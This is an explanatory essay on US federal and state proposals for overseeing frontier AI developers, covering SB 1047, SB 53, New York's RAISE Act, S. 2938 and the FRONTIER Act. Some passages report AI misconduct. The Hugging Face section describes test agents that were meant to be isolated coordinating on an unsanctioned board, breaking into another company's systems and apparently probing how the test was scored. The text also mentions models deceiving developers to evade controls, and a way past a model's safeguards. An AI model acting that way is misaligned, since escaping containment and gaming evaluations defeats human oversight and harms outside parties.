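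Courts would set further limits. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may protect some algorithms and outputs but does not rule out regulation. It finds a more practical difficulty in the constitutional right to a fair procedure. If a company spent $100 million on a model and the agency then refused to license it, the company would argue that the government had taken away its existing right to use the model. The law would need to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, so that companies and officials know when a refusal requires notice and a hearing.

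### Changes of position since 2023

Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025 that requiring companies to obtain government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for the United States' lead in the technology. Two years earlier he had called for companies to need a licence to release such systems. By 2025 OpenAI's models were much more capable than GPT-4, so by his original reasoning the need for a licence had grown.

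Competition with China explains some of the change, but Altman had already raised it in 2023. When Welch asked him what could go wrong with an agency, his first answer was that it might slow American companies and let China or another country move ahead. He later gave that danger more weight. Washington's politics had also changed, since President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI and wanted fewer restrictions. OpenAI risked little by asking for licensing when it concerned future models, and would have risked much more once those models were nearly ready to sell.

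Altman has since changed his position again. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (X and Sharma, 2026) reports that he, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now back calls to slow AI down, and suggests that the three men's reasons may be self-serving. Supporting a slowdown does not imply supporting a licensing agency, because companies could agree to slow down among themselves, and an agency could approve new models as fast as companies finished them.

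The federal government has also avoided licensing. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets companies voluntarily share frontier models with federal evaluators. According to a paper from the Hoover Institution, the order explicitly forbids interpreting it as authorising compulsory licensing or approval before release. Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to hinder American leadership in AI.

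Kapoor and Narayanan's position has changed less. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent beings. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect people and organisations to adapt to it more slowly than its abilities improve. Their case against licensing therefore never depended on believing that AI was unimportant.

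They favour a range of defences and argue that resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, should be central because governments have neglected it most. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues also recommended some defences of this kind, such as having companies that make DNA to order check requests for dangerous sequences. These checks work whether or not the customer's AI model had a licence, but they do nothing against a cyberattack, and a determined customer might find a supplier that doesn't check. Defences that depend on thousands of organisations also take time to build, which is one reason supporters of licensing wanted to delay the most dangerous models as well.

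## California's Frontier Model Division and New York's AI office, 2024–2026

While Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing plan stalled in Washington, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill to create a Frontier Model Division that would supervise the companies training the largest models. Over six months legislators moved most of the division's powers elsewhere or dropped them, and Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the amended bill. California's next law on frontier models gave the work to existing offices. New York chose to add a small AI office to its financial regulator.

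### The division as introduced

The first text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), put the Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology, which oversees the government's computer projects. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and others of similar ability. At the time, no publicly released model had been trained with that many operations.

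Before training such a model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", meaning an ability to make certain disasters much easier to cause, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. A developer that could rule this out would have sent the division a certificate explaining why, signed under penalty of perjury, and been exempt from most other duties. It could qualify by showing that the model would perform worse on every relevant test than one already covered by such a certificate, but a company building the most capable model yet could not have done this.

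A developer that could not rule out the danger could still train the model, but it would have to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol describing its tests. It would send the division the protocol and, each year, a certificate of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model.

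The division would have published summaries of the certificates, released incident reports without company names, and accredited private auditors whom developers could choose to hire. It would also have advised the governor on when an AI incident called for a state of emergency, and drafted jury instructions for lawsuits over AI. Its strongest power would have been to issue safety guidance, which developers without the first kind of certificate would have had to implement.

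But the division could not have fined a company or stopped a release. It would have advised the attorney general, who could have sued for up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. A court could have ordered a company to delete a model only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Fees from developers would have covered the division's costs. The fees would have gone into a special fund that the division could spend only with the Legislature's approval.

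### A board above the division

In June 2024 the Assembly's privacy committee gave the division more power. From 2027 the division would set the amount of compute that brought a model under the law. From 2028 a developer would need a certificate from an auditor accredited by the division before releasing a model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), describes how these powers would let the division decide whom the law covered and how strictly to apply it. The committee therefore created a five-member Board of Frontier Models to supervise the division, and moved both to the Government Operations Agency. The open-source community, the AI industry and universities would each have one seat, and leaders of the two legislative houses would appoint the other members.

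The committee wanted an adjustable threshold partly because of fine-tuning, in which someone trains an existing model further on new data. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for modified copies until someone else had used almost a third of the original compute. Leaked figures, which may be unreliable, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI said fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after roughly 200,000 tokens, about one part in 65 million. This suggests that someone could change a model's behaviour with far less compute than the bill's threshold, a weakness the EU's one-third rule shares.

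The committee also removed the exemption for models that developers certified as harmless before training. The California Chamber of Commerce had called the exemption a catch-22, because a company cannot test a model that does not yet exist. That objection was sound, but the Chamber exaggerated when it said the catch-22 would prevent companies from training frontier models at all. The February text let them train without the exemption if they took precautions.

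Both the committee and Wiener denied that the bill created a licensing system. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), a letter to two prominent start-up investors, the senator wrote that developers would not need the government's permission to train or release a model. That was literally true, because no official would have had to approve a model. But under the June amendments, a company could not have released its model after 2027 without an auditor's certificate. This comes close to pre-market approval by private firms, as in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets.

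### Arguments about the new body

The largest companies mostly attacked SB 1047 as a whole. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI* (2024) reports that Google said the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and that Meta said it would deter innovation. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that IBM opposed it outright. In August OpenAI opposed it too, stressing its support for federal regulation (OpenAI 2024). That preference was consistent with Altman's request to Congress the year before for a federal licence, but SB 1047 would have demanded much less of the company than a licence.

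Other opponents criticised the division itself. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected to the fees. It also argued that, because the bill by then covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, the division would have a reason to investigate companies' finances. The worry about fees seems overstated. If the division had cost $10 million a year and five companies had split that equally, each would have paid $2 million, a small sum beside the cost of training. The point about finances is stronger, although the bill left developers to make a reasonable estimate of their own training costs.

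The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) warned that a developer could go to prison for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the division. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so a mistaken prediction would not count.

Anthropic made the most detailed case against the division. Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly on 23 July that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and that it would support the bill if legislators changed it. But it called the division's mandate "broad yet vague" and noted that officials had no experience building frontier models. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The company feared that state officials would settle on the wrong precautions.

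Anthropic proposed that developers write and publish their own protocols. Before any catastrophe, the state would act only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. After a catastrophe, courts would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the company was liable. The division would have no standards to write and therefore nothing to do. The plan relies heavily on the threat of lawsuits, so, like Scherer's liability scheme, it is weak against very large disasters. A state can reduce the problem of inexperienced officials by hiring people from the industry.

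The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill. Its supporters included California's main council of service workers' unions and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They argued mainly for the safety duties, and few made a case for the division itself. The committee came closest, saying that a board with varied members would keep the division's work "fair and free of bias".

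### The August amendments

On 15 August Wiener removed the division from the bill. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, says this answered worries about "excessive institutional overhead". Three of the division's jobs went to the Government Operations Agency, and the board grew to nine members. The table compares three versions of the bill. The last is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which both houses passed at the end of August.

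| Power | February 2024 | June 2024 | Passed in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive companies' safety statements and incident reports | Division | Division | Attorney general |
| Write safety guidance | Division; many developers must implement it | Division; developers must consider it | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval; developers must consider it |
| Change the compute threshold | Nobody | Division, from 2027 | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval |
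| Oversee auditors | Division accredits them; audits optional | Division accredits them; certificate needed before release from 2028 | Government Operations Agency writes binding rules; yearly audits from 2026 |
| Charge developers fees | Division | Division | Nobody |
| Advise the governor on AI emergencies | Division | Division | Nobody |
| Sue developers | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, with most penalties only after harm or an imminent threat |

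One opponent, the newsletter From the New World, complained that the division had been eliminated "in name only", since the board survived. The complaint is partly fair, because no regulation or guidance could take effect without the board's approval. But the board had been in the bill since June as the division's supervisor, and it did not take over the division's staff, fees or reports. The reports would have gone to the attorney general, who also enforces the rest of California's laws, and no office would have had the main job of reading them.

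The governor would have chosen five of the board's nine members and could have dismissed them at will, giving the governor control of a majority. Members would have been barred from having a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The industry member would therefore have had to come from a company too small for the law to cover, or give up any stake in a larger one.

The amendments also strengthened some duties by requiring developers to publish redacted copies of their protocols and audit reports, which earlier versions had them send to the division. Anthropic later told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk said California should probably pass it.

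### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) mentions the board once, in describing the bill, and does not object to the board. His main criticism was that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and so imposed strict standards on even basic functions of a large system.

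Newsom was right that the law could have missed a cheap but dangerous model. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but only the Legislature could have changed the minimum cost of $100 million. His complaint about basic functions is weaker, since the same model can serve both harmless and harmful purposes, as Senator Hirono had pointed out in 2023. Addressing the first criticism would also mean covering more models, while addressing the second would mean covering fewer uses. Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

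Newsom said California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and might need its own approach if Congress did nothing. He asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help the state develop workable rules.

### SB 53 and California's existing offices

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and to report on new models before releasing them. It does not specify which precautions they must take. The law is much closer to what Anthropic had asked for in 2024 than to SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed it.

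SB 53 splits the division's old work among offices that already existed:

- The Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with wildfires and earthquakes, receives reports of critical safety incidents. From 2027 it must publish an anonymous summary each year.
- The Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, including that of a frontier model.
- The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation and must publish yearly summaries of whistleblowers' reports.
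- The Government Operations Agency plans CalCompute, a public computing centre for researchers that SB 1047 had also included.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident, as Anthropic had wanted, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state may share the reports with federal officials but does not have to release them to the public, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

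SB 53 created no new agency, probably because the bill left one little to do. The veto alone does not explain the absence, since Newsom had not objected to the board. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, legislators tried to satisfy opponents by dropping independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and removing the attorney general's power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation. With no auditors to supervise, thresholds to set or guidance to write, an agency would mostly have received documents and occasionally sued.

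A $1 million penalty under SB 53 is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the law counts as large. Under SB 1047, the 2024 bill, a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train could have brought a penalty ten times as large, but usually only after harm or an imminent threat. The attorney general can use SB 53's smaller penalty earlier and in more cases, for example when a company fails to publish its framework.

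### New York's office

New York's Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Under that version, developers would have dealt with the state's attorney general. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, on condition that legislators amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments replaced much of the text with California's wording. The Senate passed them 58–1, and Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

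New York took the opposite approach from California on who should oversee companies. The amendments require developers to report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services instead of to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The department, which supervises banks and insurers, will now also oversee large AI developers outside finance.

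The office reports to the department's superintendent. It can:

- write regulations to carry out the law
- receive developers' incident reports, due within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days
- enforce some of the duties on large developers, while the attorney general enforces others
- accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own

The main advantage of New York's office over California's arrangement is its power to write regulations. If a company's published framework is too vague to be useful, New York's office could issue a more detailed rule, while California's officials can sue only if the framework breaks the law as written. But New York's office must stay within the state's law, which leaves the choice of precautions to the company. It cannot license a model or delay its release.

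The definition of an incident limits what the office will learn. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a company must report losing control of a model if the loss causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a similar break-in would probably be reportable in New York only if the agents had deceived their developer in this way. SB 1047's definition was broader because it covered a model acting without a user's request whenever this clearly increased the risk of a critical harm.

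The office exists mostly in statute. *New York joins California*, Davis Polk's account of the signing, called it "as-yet-unnamed". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has yet had to send the office a report. Because the office belongs to a department that already has lawyers and investigators, it should be able to start faster than a new agency could. But it will have to compete for the attention of a superintendent who mainly regulates banks and insurers.

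### The executive order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order that PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes as an attempt to take control of AI regulation from the states. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. It threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. It also asked officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override many state AI laws.

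A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order left New York's office and the duties of California's agencies in place. SB 53 took effect three weeks later, and New York finished its amendments in March. To defeat either law in court, the Justice Department would need to show that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. A conflict with federal law is hard to show while Congress has passed no law on frontier models. On constitutional grounds, the department might argue that a state is regulating business in the rest of the country, but New York's law applies only to activities within the state.

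The order's supporters complained that companies would face different rules in every state. New York copied California's framework, which weakens that complaint because a company can largely use the same documents in both states. The new office could strengthen the complaint again by writing regulations that California does not have, which gives its officials a reason to be cautious. Congress could settle the matter by preempting state laws, as several federal bills would.

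## Oversight inside existing federal departments, 2024–2026

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted an independent body to license AI developers. On 29 September 2025 they introduced a much weaker proposal, S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would create a seven-year testing programme inside the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part but would not need a licence.

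Other members of Congress proposed AI oversight by existing departments, most often the Department of Commerce. By 2026, the main House bill proposed licensing the private organisations that check AI companies, but not the companies themselves.

### The Energy Department's testing programme

S. 2938 would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The senators' 2023 outline named GPT-4 as a model whose developer would need a licence, but outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about a fifth of the bill's threshold. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress passed a law approving it.

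A developer would have to take part in the programme and hand over whatever the Secretary requested, including code, training data and model weights. A developer that did not comply could not release a covered system, whether by selling access or by publishing the weights. The duties would begin when the developer took steps to start a training run, so officials could examine a model long before its release.

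The department would run classified tests, including attempts to get round a model's safeguards. It would look for signs that a system might escape control, deceive its operators, help a foreign adversary build weapons or endanger infrastructure. It would also look for significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets, though a laboratory can do much less to measure a model's effect on wages than to test whether it helps with a nerve agent.

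The bill's main weakness is that the Secretary could not block a model for doing badly in the tests. If a model gave reliable instructions for making a nerve agent, the department would send the developer a formal report and recommend safeguards, but a developer that had cooperated fully could still release the model. The licensing body proposed in 2023 could have refused permission.

The penalty for not taking part, or for releasing a system without doing so, would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. The minimum comes to $365 million a year, which is most of the revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year but less than 2 percent for one that takes in $20 billion. The larger company might decide to pay, though a court could set a higher fine.

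Hawley and Blumenthal still left room for licensing. Their bill would require the Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with recommendations on standards, certification, licensing and any new agency or office needed. The programme would also prepare options, including nationalisation, for dealing with AI that matches or exceeds people in most tasks and could escape their control. Hawley presented the bill as a way for Congress and the public to be "better informed about potential risks" (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). Testing before deciding on permanent oversight is sensible if the tests are still immature, as critics of licensing had argued in 2023, but it also means that the strongest powers would arrive years later, if at all.

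### The Romney group's four options

In April 2024 another group of senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, had already published a framework that considered where to put AI oversight. It covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office, describes federal oversight of the hardware, development and release of the most advanced models. Developers would have needed a licence before releasing such a model.

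The senators left open who would issue the license. *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* gives a reason for each candidate. Commerce already had NIST and the bureau that enforces export controls. Energy had the national laboratories, powerful computers and long experience with classified information. A new agency would suit risks that did not fit neatly into any existing agency's work. The fourth option was a body to coordinate existing agencies, according to KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence*.

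In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan proposed placing AI oversight in the Department of Commerce. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there, led by a Senate-confirmed head with national security experience. Eight other agencies would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more, and the office could have hired up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on pay and appointment. These staffing provisions were a practical answer to the old objection that a new regulator could not recruit experts.

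The bill no longer used the word "licence" for release, but it kept much of the power to control it. A developer would have tested its model with an evaluation designed by the office and submitted the results. The office would then have had 90 days to complete any review, and could have prohibited the release if the safeguards were insufficient. The developer could have asked for a second review and then appealed to the Commerce Secretary, with 90 days allowed for each. A dispute that went through all three stages could have lasted about nine months, in an industry that releases new models every few months.

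The office would first have estimated what a person could do without a frontier model, then looked for any increase in risk from using one. A model that repeated a recipe from a chemistry textbook would have added little risk, while one that corrected a beginner's mistakes might have added a lot. The office could have required tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, not for biased hiring or most forms of deception.

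Companies would also have had to report to the office any data centre able to perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a centre would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. The company in the earlier example, with 25,000 chips, has only a quarter of that capacity, so the reporting rule would have covered its finished model but not its data centre.

The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, the same day Romney retired from the Senate. The bill would have given an office inside a department more control over releases than Hawley and Blumenthal's later programme, so moving away from a separate agency did not by itself require weaker powers.

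### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Commerce Department already has a small AI testing body. The Biden administration set it up within NIST as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, sometimes before release. It also writes guidelines on AI security and evaluates foreign models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. It cannot fine companies, stop releases or require developers to submit models.

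The Commerce Department created the centre by its own decision, so a later secretary could close it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026) would keep the centre in NIST but rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

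Commerce was also able to stop access to two models that month without any AI law. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

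The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation usually wary of regulation, saw the episode as a reason to pass a light federal law. It criticised the evaluation as improvised and lacking published rules, and preferred a system in which companies could know in advance what they had to do. Unlike Altman's 2023 argument for oversight, this one starts from the fact that officials can already interrupt an AI company's business, and concludes that Congress should regulate how they do it.

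### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have written CAISI into law, raised its budget to $100 million a year and put it in charge of licensing private auditors. Most provisions would have expired after three years, which the Cato Institute thought too short for such an elaborate system because companies and officials would have to dismantle it almost as soon as it was running.

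On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues from both parties introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Its requirements are tiered by company size, and each tier adds to the duties of the one before (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents |
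| Large | Those with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to assess the company continuously |

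Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, told Ripon Advance that the bill would reach only a handful of companies and spare start-ups. But a company would leave the lowest tier only if it met both the revenue and the spending tests, so one that had spent $5 billion on AI without selling anything would have no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor. Carpenter had warned that an AI company, unlike a drug company, can profit from a product it never releases, and the revenue test would miss such a company.

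The bill allows officials to raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not to lower them. If developers learned to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it. California's SB 1047 would have let officials change the compute threshold in either direction.

#### Auditors and verifiers

An auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework, while a verifier, with access to unredacted records at any time, would judge whether the framework and the company's precautions were good enough. Only verifiers would need a federal licence. To get one, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain which tests it would use. It could lose the licence if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had spotted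 the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill the most promising proposal to date. He liked its use of licensed verifiers because Congress would not have to write technical standards that soon went out of date. The arrangement resembles the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed and has the same weakness, because developers choose and hire the organisations that judge them. To address this, the bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and an annual report by Congress's auditors on whether verifiers remain independent.

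The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have verifiers judge whether a model's protections are enough to make its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would have an expected loss of $1 billion. A successful frontier model could easily bring benefits worth more than that, so on a literal reading it would pass. The FDA also weighs benefits against harm, but a cancer patient accepts the risk of a drug in return for a chance of recovery, while the people who died in an AI disaster might never have used the model. The Commerce Department could reduce this problem in its minimum requirements for assessments, for example by giving extra weight to mass deaths.

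#### Incident reports and emergency orders

Every frontier developer would have to report theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and some kinds of deception by a model. Developers would have to report loss of control even if nobody was hurt, whereas New York's law requires a report only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending danger of serious harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost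 $10 million a day, and doing so deliberately would be a crime.

No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit looks like a response to the June export controls, though it might not have prevented them. Officials could still have argued that they were restricting exports for ordinary national security reasons.

#### Who would run it

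A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would be in charge. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill creates this post in one line of its definitions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, licences for verifiers and which changes to a model count as substantial, but the bill does not describe the staff who would do this work. In 2024, by contrast, senators had specified the fields of expertise such an office would need and how it could hire.

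Under the July bill, officials could seek fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, or stop a model when catastrophe was imminent, but they would have no general power to order repairs. A verifier who found a weak safeguard could prescribe corrections, but verifiers are private contractors hired by the developers.

In November 2026 Trahan proposed revisions that address both criticisms. They would set up an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let it order companies to make corrections. The office could, for example, require a company to fix its protection against theft before the danger became an emergency. The revisions bring the bill closer to creating a conventional regulator, although developers would still not need permission to release a model.

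*Congress moves at tech pace* also criticizes the July bill for dropping the June draft's whistleblower protections, which covered employees throughout the AI industry. An employee could confidentially report a dangerous model to the Under Secretary, but the bill would not stop the employer from firing them for it. Regulators depend on such reports because a company knows far more about its unreleased models than any outsider does.

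### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced the break-in by OpenAI's agents a week before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill. OpenAI had prompted the models, one of them unreleased, to attempt complex attacks in an internal test of their hacking ability. In August the independent evaluator METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

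Most earlier plans focused on release. The 2024 review office would have examined a model that a company was about to deploy, and S. 2938 would penalize companies that release a model without having taken part in testing. Neither would have stopped OpenAI from running this experiment. Under S. 2938, officials might have tested the model earlier, but they could only have recommended containment measures.

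The FRONTIER Act does better on this point. It would require large developers to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally, and OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in as a loss of control. Because the damage was far below $1 billion, the Commerce Secretary might still have lacked grounds for an emergency order without finding that a much larger harm was impending.

The idea of covering internal use predates the break-in, since the June draft already required companies to plan for models that evade oversight inside the company. But the incident made the danger much easier to explain and led to new demands. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a sponsor of the act, wanted to add rules on containing models during tests. He also pushed for a committee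 to amend and vote on the bill in September.

On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in emergencies such as a loss of control. A company without a working switch could owe $2 million a day, and one that ignored an order $20 million. A switch would help most if someone noticed the problem in time. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, a shutdown order would have limited the damage, but it would not have prevented the break-in.

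In September Hawley and Blumenthal used the hacking to press for a vote on S. 2938, writing to congressional leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Public warnings by current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also added to the pressure that month. On 16 September Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

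The incident strengthened the evidence for oversight but did not change the minds of the leaders who controlled the timetable. Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and signalled that the House would not act before a recess that lasted until after the November election. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

### The dispute over state laws

The June draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but let them regulate how people used AI. The Cato Institute compared this to cars, where federal rules cover how companies build them and state rules cover how people drive them. It doubted that the division would work in practice, because a company might adopt California's rules on use everywhere to avoid running different versions in different states.

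Groups that wanted stricter AI regulation disliked the ban on state rules even when they supported other parts of the draft. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He argued that states had protected the public while Congress stalled. His group ran advertisements against the idea in Trahan's home state. Some conservatives also opposed preemption. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

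The FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban on state laws to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. It mainly targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. States could keep their general laws, their rules on the use of AI and their protections for children. A California law on disclosing training data, which the June draft would have overridden, would probably stay in force. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules.

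This is a more reasonable exchange than the June version, because the bill would replace the state duties it removes with broadly similar federal ones. But if preemption took effect at once, companies would have neither set of duties for at least a year, because large developers would have that long to publish their first federal framework. A court might also strike down part of the federal law after it had displaced the state laws, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as a serious risk.

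Preemption is also the main benefit companies would get from a federal law, and its supporters want it in any final agreement. When Senator Maria Cantwell published her own framework for frontier AI, Londono (2026) responded for the Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law would help only if it replaced the patchwork of state rules.

### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

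In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without claiming that she had neglected her duties. Slaughter sued, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the president.

The ruling removed much of the reason for preferring a commission to an office in a department. Congress could still create the licensing body that Hawley and Blumenthal wanted in 2023, but the president could probably dismiss its members at will. In that case, Congress would pay for new premises, lawyers and other staff without getting the independence that had justified the expense. The senators had introduced S. 2938 nine months earlier, so the ruling does not explain why they changed course.

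A commission would keep some advantages, since several members have to agree before it acts, members who disagree can publish their reasons, and the Senate has to confirm each member. The July version of the FRONTIER Act lacks even Senate confirmation, because the Commerce Secretary alone would appoint the Under Secretary. Restoring the Senate vote that the 2024 bill required would be an easy way to make the post less dependent on one politician.

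The FRONTIER Act has other safeguards against political abuse. Emergency orders expire, the Secretary must justify them, courts can review them, and Congress receives regular reports. The Cato Institute thought private verifiers might also prevent a government from inventing safety problems to punish a company it disliked. These safeguards all guard against an official who does too much. If a verifier reported an imminent danger and the Secretary did nothing, the company could carry on. The recent retreat of the federal civil rights agencies shows this worry is realistic.

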